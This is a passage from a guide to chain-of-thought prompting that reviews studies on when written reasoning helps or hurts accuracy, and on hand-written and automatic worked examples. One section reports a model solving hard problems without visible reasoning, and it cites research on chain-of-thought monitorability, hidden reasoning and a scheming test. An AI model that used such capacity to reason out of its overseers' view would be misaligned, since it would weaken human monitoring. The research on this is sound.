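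HiToM also produced the clearest sign of harm from too much reasoning. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning-effort setting to 69.3% at the highest, while the setting made little difference on the other two benchmarks. Some written reasoning evidently still helped on HiToM, since CoT prompting improved the accuracy of ordinary models, raising DeepSeek-V3 from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B from 52.5% to 64.7%.

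Part of the harm may come from the response limit of 2,048 tokens that Gong and colleagues set wherever a model allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly 2,000 tokens of English, so some responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer. That could also explain why Qwen3-8B did better when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, above the 55.8% it reached without reasoning.

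On LogiQA2, a set of logical reading questions, ordinary instruction-following models scored 58.4% and thinking models 54.1%. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues made this comparison in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), using four small open models of each type and about 350 questions. The ordinary models also received CoT prompts where the benchmark provided them. The result is therefore evidence against long, trained reasoning on this task, but we can learn little from it about the effect of a few written steps. Thinking models scored higher on four of the study's six benchmarks.

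### Why steps might do harm

One explanation is that models can use some patterns without being able to state them. Zheng and colleagues tested this by measuring separately how well models found the rule and how well they applied the correct rule when given it. Models were worse at finding it. On MiniSCAN, which uses an invented language, they did both correctly for only 5.3% of questions, yet CoT prompting produced the correct answer for 16.7%, so many correct answers came after an incorrect rule. Among the CoT successes on this dataset, cases where the stated rule was wrong but direct answering worked were 3.6 times as common as cases where the rule was right but direct answering failed. The model seems to pick up the pattern directly from the examples, and a badly stated rule seems to interfere with using it.

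Written steps can also lower accuracy simply by putting text between the examples and the answer. To test this, the same researchers had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew longer. Moving the model's reasoning in front of the examples raised accuracy substantially, though it remained below direct answering. Distance therefore explains only part of the loss. On two datasets, meaningless filler lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, so the content of the steps must matter too.

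A third possibility is that an early mistake carries forward. One poker game used by Jin and colleagues had a hidden rule that let certain hands of prime numbers beat three of a kind. GPT-4o suggested a pattern based on primes. After more than two and a half minutes of reasoning, o3 decided that hands with more distinct ranks win, and built its remaining rules on that. The researchers describe the process with the equation

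eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ.

Here eₖ is the error in the model's working answer after step k. The number αₖ, between −1 and 1, measures how relevant the step is, γₖ measures how strongly the step changes the working answer, and εₖ is the random error in carrying out the step. With γ = 0.5, a useful step with α = 0.8 removes 40% of the earlier error, while a misleading step with α = −0.4 increases it by 20%. Each step also adds some random error, so the theory predicts a best length, beyond which more steps increase the error.

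However, a mistake in the reasoning doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Nyandwi and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for faults in the reasoning, then counted how often a response with at least one fault still ended in the right answer. On competition mathematics, this happened in 40.8% of faulty responses from thinking models and 17.8% of those from ordinary models. On LogiQA2, it happened less often with thinking models (11.1%) than with ordinary ones (24.5%), probably because a model can check a calculation, while a misreading of an argument may look consistent throughout.

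*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead attributes the errors to the model's limited capacity for attention. That would be consistent with the sonnets lowering accuracy, since they contained no faulty reasoning to carry forward.

Larni and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds variation to answers the model would already get right, making some of them wrong. The palindrome results support this only partly. Random variation should cause errors in both directions, but nearly all the losses were true palindromes that the model rejected. Thinking also helped when the prompt had no examples, even though the score was already 91.9%. A bias towards "no", somehow triggered by the examples, fits these results better.

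### Signs of harm in a small trial

Run the task with and without written steps on the same questions, using the prompt and settings planned for real use. Then look at the answers that changed:

- Many answers go from right to wrong and few go the other way. The split of 55 to 2 on palindromes is an extreme example. Read the wrong responses to see whether the correct answer appears early and then gives way to another. *BrainBench* (2026) reports this kind of reversal on trick questions about wording and everyday physics, though longer reasoning helped on questions about social intent.
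- The losses fall on one kind of answer. An overall score can hide a model that has started to say "no" too often.
- The response states a simple rule that contradicts some of the examples. If accuracy levels off at about the share of cases that the rule covers, as it did with the vehicles, the steps are probably steering the model away from the exceptions.
- Accuracy falls when the reasoning effort goes up. Change the setting and rerun the same questions, because comparing long responses with short ones is misleading when harder questions also produce longer responses.

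Before attributing a drop in accuracy to the reasoning, it helps to exclude responses that stop early or never give an answer. In the apartment task, CoT prompting cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 43% to 20% even when the best choice was clear, largely because the model often failed to return an answer. A higher token limit or a clearer answer format may fix that. If the drop remains, the next step is to repeat the test without examples in the prompt, where the task allows it. On the palindromes, removing the examples alone turned a loss into a gain.

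## Checking whether the model already reasons unprompted

Telling a model to think step by step can be redundant even if it isn't a reasoning model, because many later models write some steps unprompted. Before comparing prompting methods, it is worth checking how the model responds to the question alone.

### What models do by default

GPT-3 often answered without writing out any reasoning first, and some older or smaller chat models still do. A newer model will do the same if the output format leaves room only for the answer, such as a single letter. CoT prompting can help most in these cases.

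Other models write a few steps by default, even though their developers did not train them as reasoning models. GPT-4o, for example, often works through a hard multiple-choice science question before it picks an answer.

Reasoning models work step by step without being prompted. Hagendorff (2025) describes how they learn to do this through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer. They learn to avoid large leaps and to spread small steps over many tokens.

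*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies document, describes an Anthropic setting under which the model determines whether to think about each request and for how long. The same model can therefore reason about one question and answer the next without reasoning first.

Turning thinking off does not necessarily make a model answer directly either. With thinking off, Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, still wrote an average of 118 words per GSM8K problem, most of which must have been explanation.

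### One test, eight models and three prompts

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested eight models at the Wharton School on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked every question 25 times with each of three prompts, which gives 4,950 answers per model and prompt:

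- Direct: "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer."
- Step by step: "Think step by step."
- Default: the question with no added instruction, not even about the format of the answer.

Repeating each question 25 times let them measure consistency as well as average accuracy. They counted how many questions a model got right in every trial, in at least 90% of trials, and in at least 51%. The table shows how the step-by-step prompt changed the results compared with the direct prompt, in percentage points. The first five are ordinary models and the last three are reasoning models.

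| Model | Average accuracy | Reported changes in consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | Fewer questions always right |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | Always right: +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | Always right: no significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | Always right: −17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | +4.4, not statistically significant | Fewer questions always right |
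| o4-mini | +3.1 | Right in at least 51% of trials: +5.6 |
| o3-mini | +2.9 | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.3 | Always right: −13.1; right in at least 90%: −7.1 |

All five ordinary models had higher average scores with the step-by-step prompt, but three of them became less reliable on questions they had previously got right every time. The number of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right every time fell by 34 out of 198, or 17.2 points.

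Chain-of-thought prompting made ordinary models take 35% to 600% longer, or about 5 to 15 extra seconds per request. Reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer, which added 10 to 20 seconds because they were already slower. With the extra time, o3-mini and o4-mini scored about 3 points higher.

These results cover one benchmark and models that are now old. They also differ from those of Sprague and colleagues, who found that every model scored close to the guessing rate on GPQA with either prompt. The two studies used different selections of questions and different prompts, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

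### How the average can rise while reliability falls

In this invented example, a model answers four questions (A to D) 25 times each. When it answers directly, it always gets A and B right but seldom C or D. When it writes out its steps first, it does much better on C and D but gets A and B wrong once each.

| Question | Right with direct answering | Right with CoT prompting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 24 |
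| B | 25 | 24 |
| C | 6 | 15 |
| D | 4 | 17 |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Questions right in all 25 trials | 2 | 0 |
| Questions right in at least 90% | 2 | 2 |
| Questions right in at least 51% | 2 | 4 |

CoT prompting looks much better, no different or much worse on the same answers, depending on the threshold. The strictest threshold is very sensitive to rare errors. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly each time has about a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of answering it correctly 25 times in a row.

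Written steps probably cause such errors because the model generates hundreds of words before its answer, and those words may differ each time. Most of the resulting chains of reasoning lead to the right answer, but a few don't. Answering an easy question directly leaves fewer chances for error.

Which measure to use depends on how the answers will be used. The average suits someone who asks many different questions once each. If software acts on every answer without a check, the number of questions the model gets right every time may matter more. The 51% threshold is relevant to a system that asks each question several times and takes the most common answer.

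### Comparing with the right baseline

The gains in the Wharton table are measured against a prompt that forbids reasoning, so they partly reflect the harm of forbidding it. They don't show what a user would gain by adding "Think step by step" to an ordinary prompt. When Meincke and colleagues compared the instruction with the default prompt, it made little difference for models that already reasoned unprompted.

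A developer who adds "just give the answer" to save tokens may therefore lose accuracy without noticing. Deleting those words could recover most of the lost accuracy without adding a CoT instruction. However, the default prompt also dropped the answer-format rule, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of removing that rule from the effect of removing the instruction to just give the answer.

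The direct prompt did not turn off the built-in reasoning in the three reasoning models, so the small differences show only how much the wording of the prompt mattered. Measuring the effect of the reasoning itself requires a model whose reasoning can be turned off.

### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

The Qwen3 family allows this comparison at eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, ran each size in both modes on questions that a bright middle-school student could answer.

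On simple school mathematics, thinking helped most in models below 4 to 8 billion parameters. In larger models the benefit mostly shrank towards zero, and easy date and logic questions showed a similar pattern. When the task was to recall a fact or find one in a text, thinking made almost no difference at any size. Across the simple tasks, thinking made responses five to twenty times slower.

Even a large model still gains from a prompt to reason on harder questions, so size alone is not enough to decide whether to use one. The next table gives results for Qwen3-235B, the largest model in its family. ASDiv is a collection of school word problems sorted by grade. The easiest date questions involve finding, for example, the month 10 years and 1 month after February 1068. At level 3, the task is to find the date 3,674 days after 26 February 1068, and level 5 triples the number of days.

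| Questions | Accuracy in percent, off → on | Average words, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| ASDiv, grade 1 | 97.4 → 100.0 | 47 → 320 |
| ASDiv, grade 5 | 76.0 → 90.4 | 127 → 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8 → 91.5 | 118 → 1,022 |
| Dates, level 1 | 95.9 → 99.4 | 71 → 261 |
| Dates, level 3 | 32.2 → 52.5 | 309 → 2,486 |
| Dates, level 5 | 8.7 → 45.4 | 324 → 3,336 |

On the grade 1 problems, the model wrote seven times as much text when thinking and corrected 5 of 195 answers. On GSM8K, thinking raised its score by almost 17 points. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the extra computation on GSM8K still brought no measurable gain, largely because the model could already solve most of the problems. That computation is hard to avoid in practice, since nobody knows beforehand which questions the model would have got right without thinking.

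They conclude that thinking helps only in a narrow range of difficulty, between trivial questions and ones beyond the model's abilities. Their date results support the claim about trivial questions but not the one about hard questions, because the gain from thinking grew from 3.5 points at level 1 to 36.7 at level 5. Thinking did not make the model dependable on the hard levels, where accuracy stayed around 50% or lower, but it helped more there than anywhere else in the table.

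These comparisons also use a baseline in which the model writes some steps, so the gap between thinking and a bare answer could well be larger.

### How much models can solve without writing

The newest models can do a surprising amount without writing any reasoning steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) reports measurements on 37 benchmarks where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer without reasoning first. The table compares its results, in percent, with those of the earlier GPT-5.5.

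| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GSM1k (school word problems) | 84 | 97 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64 | 89 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The Wharton researchers found that written steps raised scores on GPQA Diamond by up to 13.5 points. Astra scores so high without them that it could gain at most 11. It also answered every question correctly on a test of chained lookups, where each result leads to the next, with up to ten lookups in a row. A chain of ten dependent steps would be a strong reason to ask an older model for written reasoning, but not Astra. Without writing, Astra still largely fails at puzzles such as Sudoku and KenKen, where every entry restricts many others.

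Researchers often summarise such results as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) at which the model succeeds half the time. The post puts Astra's horizon without written reasoning at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra's figure depends heavily on an assumption. Because Astra had nearly perfect scores on ten of the benchmarks, the researchers added ten imaginary ones with much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without these, the estimate is two and a half hours. One reader objected that the success rate doesn't fall smoothly with task length, so Astra may have no well-defined horizon. The estimates for individual benchmarks range from about 15 seconds for KenKen to more than two hours for monitoring an AI agent's actions.

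*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models before their release. In the institute's mathematics tests, Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and Astra itself answers far faster.

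Better basic training seems to explain part of the improvement. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when the underlying model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architectural changes also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover points to reports that Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes text through the same layers more than once, which would let it do more serial computation for each token it writes.

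Astra can also make use of meaningless text, which LaMDA and PaLM could not do in 2022. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler raised its accuracy in competition mathematics by 12.4 points. The numbers contain no intermediate results, but they give the model more tokens to process in parallel. The same filler added only 3.7 points on GPQA Diamond, and ten filler numbers lowered the score on a test of strategic scheming by 14.2 points. With a model like this, some of the gain from a longer prompt may be unrelated to its content.

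### A short check

The check needs a few dozen typical questions with known answers and access to the model's usage records.

1. Note the exact model and its thinking and effort settings. An application may use different defaults from the developer's own website, and a new version of the model can change them.

2. Send the questions with the normal prompt and no instruction to reason. Read the responses, and look up the number of reasoning tokens for each request. The visible text is not enough. OpenAI reports the count but shows only summaries of the reasoning, and in May 2026 Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left it out of the display by default, as *Beyond Training* records. Check every request, because some models think about only some of the questions. A low effort setting doesn't guarantee that the count is zero.

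3. Run the same questions again with "Think step by step" added and nothing else changed. If the model wrote steps by default, expect little difference. Add a third run with a direct-answering prompt only if shorter responses would be useful, and turn thinking off for that run if the model allows it.

4. Confirm that the instruction changed what the model wrote. When researchers added "Let's think step-by-step" to prompts for GPT-4 in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), the model sometimes wrote no reasoning, and sometimes gave its score first and the reasons afterwards. An average over such responses mixes CoT prompting with direct answering.

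5. Repeat each run at least five times. Compare the average accuracy, the number of questions that are right every time, the total tokens including hidden ones, and the waiting time.

The instruction isn't worth keeping if it adds tokens without improving accuracy. If a reasoning model needs to do better, it makes sense to try a higher effort setting before rewording the prompt. If the reasoning-token count is zero and the responses contain only answers, the model is in much the same position as GPT-3, and CoT prompting is worth testing in full.

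## Writing worked examples by hand

When a model gives answers without reasoning, a developer can instruct it to reason or show it worked examples. Wei and colleagues used solved questions with the steps written out by people. This method, called manual CoT, greatly raised the scores of the largest models of 2022. Newer models mostly do as well on mathematics with an instruction alone, so writing examples now helps mainly with older or weaker models and with unfamiliar procedures.

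### The procedure

1. Choose about eight questions like those the model will have to answer. Wei and colleagues used one set of eight for four of their five mathematics benchmarks. For the fifth, which is multiple-choice, they took four solved questions from its training data.
2. Write the steps that lead to each answer, in order, and then the answer. The people who wrote the steps for these experiments had no other instructions.
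3. Give every example the same format and closing phrase, so that a program can find the answer when the model copies them.
4. Put the new question last. The model continues the text with steps and an answer in the same form.

This is one of the eight mathematics examples, slightly reworded:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. They eat 35 of them. How many are left? |
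| Steps | Together they have 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates. They eat 35, which leaves 74 − 35 = 39. |
| Answer | The answer is 39. |

The same layout can also hold plans, as it does in self-planning for code.

### Results by task and model size

The table shows accuracy in percent, first with direct answering and then with CoT prompting. The sports task asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible.

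| Model and parameters | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 3.2 → 1.6 | 19.0 → 20.3 | 50.0 → 52.1 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 → 14.3 | 53.6 → 57.9 | 59.5 → 85.8 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0 → 2.4 | 19.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 4.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 → 46.9 | 79.5 → 73.5 | 69.6 → 82.4 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 → 4.1 | 19.8 → 24.9 | 55.1 → 75.2 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 → 29.9 | 65.4 → 68.1 | 72.1 → 93.6 |
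| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 → 56.9 | 78.1 → 79.9 | 80.5 → 95.4 |

PaLM scored 56.9% on GSM8K with worked examples, narrowly beating the previous record of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 with extra training on math word problems. The gain from worked examples depended on how many steps a problem needed. The largest GPT-3's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on problems with a single operation but rose from 33.8% to 91.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems.

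Wei and colleagues concluded that the method worked only in models with about 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often gave no answer that the marking program could read. The threshold was not sharp, since the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM also tripled its score on GSM8K. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the threshold keeps falling, partly because developers now train models on written reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, made its large gain on GSM8K with only 8 billion parameters.

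### What the ablations rule out

An ablation changes or removes one part of a method to find out whether that part matters. Wei and colleagues ran three ablations on the largest version of LaMDA. The table gives accuracy in percent. MAWPS is a collection of easier arithmetic problems. The last-letter task is to join the final letters of two words, so "Amy Brown" becomes "yn".

| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters |
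|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| Steps, then the answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | Not tested |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 |
| The answer, then steps | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 |

The equation test checks whether reasoning steps help only by getting the model to write down the right equation. On GSM8K, the steps do more than that. In one problem, a player scores 4 points in the first half of a game and 25% more in the second. Asked for an equation, LaMDA wrote a muddled one and answered 6. With steps in words, it worked out 5 points for the second half and 9 in total. On MAWPS, where the equation is easier to work out from the question, writing the equation alone gave nearly half of the gain from steps in words.

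The test with dots shows that extra tokens alone don't explain LaMDA's improvement, but it doesn't rule out that explanation for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Putting the steps after the answer tests whether the examples merely remind the model of useful knowledge. If that were all they did, the steps should have helped in either position.

### Number, order and author

Most of the evidence on how to write the examples also comes from LaMDA, because tests on the other models were too expensive.

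Eight examples was a practical limit because LaMDA's prompt could hold only 1,024 tokens. Chain-of-thought prompting still outperformed direct answering with fewer examples. Current models accept hundreds of examples, but according to *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), research on such long prompts has focused almost entirely on tasks that don't involve reasoning. The paper treats whether adding many more worked solutions helps as an open question.

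The order of the examples mattered little on most tasks. When Wei and colleagues shuffled them five times, the standard deviation of the GSM8K score was 0.4 points. The exception was coin flips, where the model tracks whether a coin is still heads up. With two of the three sets of examples, the standard deviation was 8 to 11 points, probably because the answers are all yes or no, and several examples in a row with the same answer bias the model towards it. For a task with only a few possible answers, it makes sense to mix examples with different answers and to try more than one order.

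The choice of author can matter more. Three of the researchers independently wrote steps for the same questions, with these results in percent:

| Task | Direct answering | Writer A | Writer B | Writer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| Sports | 59.5 | 85.8 | 75.4 | 81.1 |
| Last letters | 5.8 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 68.1 |
| Coin flip | 49.0 | 99.6 | 77.5 | 71.4 |

All three writers' examples beat direct answering on every task, but on coin flips writers A and C were 28.2 points apart. Some of that gap may come from the order of the examples, because writer C's were also the most sensitive to shuffling. Writer C had the highest score on GSM8K but the lowest on both letters and coins. In an early trial on reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers couldn't write examples that worked, while a third wrote a set that led the model to solve the task perfectly.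 One failed set of examples is therefore weak evidence that the method doesn't suit a task.

### Length, difficulty and similarity

Writer A also wrote a terse version of the mathematics examples. It lowered LaMDA's score on GSM8K from 14.3% to 11.1% but raised its scores on three sets of easier problems by 1 to 2 points, so terse steps seem to be enough for short problems.

The examples don't have to come from the benchmark itself. Prompts with three random sets of solutions by GSM8K's crowd workers scored about 12.6% on that benchmark, slightly less than prompts with the researchers' own examples. But the crowd workers' solutions had at most two steps, so the comparison can't show whether harder examples would have helped.

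Fu and colleagues proposed in 2023 choosing the questions with the most steps as examples. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this method and several other ways of choosing examples on two Qwen2.5 models. With four or six examples, Fu's method beat an instruction alone by about 0.2 points on GSM8K, a difference of two or three questions. On the harder problems in MATH, nearly every way of choosing examples did worse than using none.

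A developer with a large stock of solved questions can instead pick the ones most similar to each new question. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with human-written solutions, GPT-3's score on GSM8K rose only from 46.9% to 48.0%. Its score on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, rose from 35.8% to 39.7%, or about ten questions out of 254. Choosing similar questions is riskier when a model writes the solutions, as the faulty examples for the potato problem showed.

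### Whether the steps must be correct

Two experiments from 2022 seem to give opposite answers. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the eight mathematics examples so that the steps made no sense, though seven of the eight still ended in the right answer. In one example, Leah's sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, then 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39 are left, although the 6 appears nowhere in the problem.

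They also tried scrambling the order of the steps and replacing them with steps about a different problem. The table shows percent accuracy on 800 GSM8K questions. The first two models are successive versions of GPT-3, and Flan-PaLM is PaLM with extra training on worked solutions.

| Steps in the examples | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
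| Correct | 48.5 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid, but about the question | 39.5 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| Scrambled | 23.1 | 31.0 | 64.2 |
| About a different problem | 11.0 | 16.2 | 64.5 |

With invalid examples, text-davinci-002 kept about four fifths of its accuracy. When its answer was right, its own steps were almost always sound, so it wasn't imitating the invalid ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could already reason from its training, and that the examples mainly showed it what form the response should take. Even so, the invalid steps lowered accuracy by 9 points, or 72 questions out of 800, which is a good reason to check the examples.

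Zhang and colleagues report much larger losses in an appendix to the Auto-CoT paper. They shuffled one component among ordinary hand-written examples, so that each example had, say, another example's answer. GPT-3's accuracy on MultiArith fell from 91.7% to 73.8% with shuffled questions, 43.8% with shuffled reasoning steps and 17.0% with shuffled answers.

The two teams used the same version of GPT-3 but damaged the examples differently. Wang and colleagues' invalid steps are still about Leah's chocolates and still lead to the stated answer. Shuffling the answers breaks that link, so Leah's steps might lead to 39 while the example gives the answer as 8. A model that copies this pattern will give answers unrelated to its own steps. The results are compatible if examples can still help when their logic is bad, but not when their steps and answers don't match.

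Shuffling the questions leaves each solution intact but attached to the wrong problem, much like the last row of the table. Accuracy fell by 18 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and by 37.5 in Wang and colleagues', where it ended up below direct answering. The difference may arise because MultiArith is the easier benchmark, or because each shuffled solution still matched a question elsewhere in the prompt, whereas the replacement steps in the other experiment matched nothing. Neither experiment separates these explanations.

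Later results mostly suggest that models can tolerate faulty logic in their examples. GPT-4-Turbo scored 98.9% on coin flips with correct examples and 96.8% with incorrect ones. Zhang and colleagues found that one or two wrong answers among eight automatically generated examples did little harm.

Wrong steps can help if the prompt labels them as wrong. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) placed a wrong explanation after the right one in each of four examples. They made the wrong explanations automatically by shuffling the numbers in the correct steps. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on 500 GSM8K questions rose from 69.2% with ordinary chain-of-thought examples to 79.0%. The ordinary examples may have been a weak baseline, though, since accuracy with them was lower than with direct answering on three of the seven benchmarks.

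### Problems larger than the examples

A worked example is most valuable if the model can apply its method to bigger problems. Wei and colleagues found some evidence that models can do this. After seeing examples of joining the last letters of two words, the largest PaLM model did the same with four words correctly 63% of the time. It failed at the four-word task when it answered directly.

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the idea on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which the model lists the moves that rearrange a set of blocks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20. The table gives percent accuracy on 261 of these problems.

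| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 3.8 | 10.0 | 19.1 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 10.3 | 21.0 |
| Examples that check each move, for any planning problem | 6.9 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| Examples of a method for any arrangement of blocks | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Examples of building one stack | 59.3 | 24.5 | 40.6 |

Accuracy dropped sharply with every prompt tested as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. An ordinary planning program solves all of these problems. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of learning the method, and that examples help only when they fit the problem very closely.

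The loss of accuracy on tall stacks is good evidence for the first claim. The table supports the second less well, because the examples had to be about blocks but not about this exact task. For GPT-4, examples of the general blocks method came within 8 points of the narrowest ones, and for Claude 3 Opus they did better.

Other tasks gave mixed results. On coin flips, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes with up to four flips, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until there were 31. With longer lists of words, its last-letter answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. It also failed on long arithmetic expressions, which resemble 3/(9 − (5 + 1)) but have many more operations, even though it got all 118 possible single-digit calculations right when given them one at a time. The researchers conclude that errors in individual steps don't explain the failure. That doesn't quite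 follow, because the single calculations don't test whether the model can copy the remaining terms correctly after each step, as it must in a long expression.

All three models date from before reasoning models, so their scores are out of date, but the test is still easy to repeat. If the examples have 3 steps but real cases have up to 12, a developer should measure accuracy separately at 3, 6 and 12 steps, and include a long example if accuracy falls as the steps increase.

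### What examples add for newer models

Cheng and colleagues tested whether models from 2024 still needed worked examples for mathematics. They used Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 and several others, on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and the tests compared this instruction alone with the same instruction plus examples.

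Wei and colleagues' examples seemed to help at first, but they had mainly taught the models to finish in a form that a widely used marking program could read. The program took the last number in each response as the answer. Models without examples often put their answer in a box instead, so the program marked some correct answers wrong. When the researchers changed the program to read the box, the instruction alone beat the prompts with examples.

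Better examples made little difference. The researchers tried examples written by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, and by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. These usually worked better than the traditional examples but only occasionally better than the instruction alone. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" did little or no harm to the largest Qwen2.5 model's performance.

Older and weaker models did benefit from examples. Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen-7B and Llama 3.2 1B all improved clearly, even with the corrected marking. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small but newer model, did best without examples. Training therefore seems to matter more than size, which fits the finding that scrambling the steps made little difference to Flan-PaLM.

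Cheng and colleagues' own error counts cast doubt on their suggested explanation for their results, that strong models largely ignore the examples. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got almost the same number of questions wrong with and without eight examples, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. Another 92 were wrong only without examples, and 91 only with them. The examples changed whether the model was right on 183 questions, about one in seven, but barely changed the total.

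The study covers only mathematics and no reasoning models. Examples may hurt those models, since they lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy with thinking on in the palindrome test by Larni and colleagues. But that was a single task about letters, so we can't tell from it whether worked solutions would help a reasoning model with an unfamiliar procedure, such as a company's own rules for approving refunds.

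For a current model, it makes sense to start with an instruction that also specifies the answer format, and to check that the marking program can read the result. If accuracy is still too low, two to four worked examples are an easy next thing to try. Reading the answers that change will show whether the examples fixed the reasoning or only the format. A clearer instruction can usually fix the format with fewer tokens.

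## Building worked examples automatically with Auto-CoT

Auto-CoT saves people the work of writing examples by having the model write the solutions, but some of those solutions will be wrong. The method is designed mainly to limit the effect of these errors.

### How similar examples spread mistakes

A model can produce its own worked examples by solving existing questions with zero-shot CoT. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing those questions, using GPT-3 on the 600 problems in MultiArith. GPT-3 scored 86.2% with examples made from eight random questions and 82.8% with examples made from the eight questions most similar to the new one. It scored 78.7% with zero-shot CoT alone and 91.7% with hand-written examples.

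The potato problem shows what went wrong. These are two of the worked examples from each prompt:

| Examples | Question | GPT-3's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 9 potatoes, 7 already cooked, 3 minutes each. How long will the rest take? | 21 | 6 |
| Similar | 13 potatoes, 5 already cooked, 6 minutes each. How long will the rest take? | 78 | 48 |
| Random | 79 pictures, 44 in one album and the rest in 5 others. How many are in each of the 5? | 15 | 7 |
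| Random | 15 people at a restaurant, 8 of them children who eat free. Adults pay 5 dollars. What is the bill? | 43 | 35 |

GPT-3 gave the wrong answer of 135 minutes after the similar examples and the correct answer of 63 after the random ones, even though all four examples had wrong answers. Both potato examples include the time for potatoes that are already cooked, and GPT-3 made the same mistake in the new problem. One random example divides incorrectly, and the other adds the number of children to a bill. GPT-3 could not copy either mistake because neither has an equivalent in the potato problem.

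The results for the whole dataset fit this explanation. Zero-shot CoT had failed on 128 of the 600 problems. GPT-3 still got 60 of those wrong (46.9%) with similar examples and 33 (25.8%) with random ones. The overall scores imply that it also got about 43 other problems wrong with similar examples and about 50 with random ones. The lower score with similar examples therefore came entirely from the problems Zero-shot CoT had already failed on, since GPT-3 made slightly fewer new mistakes with them than with random examples.

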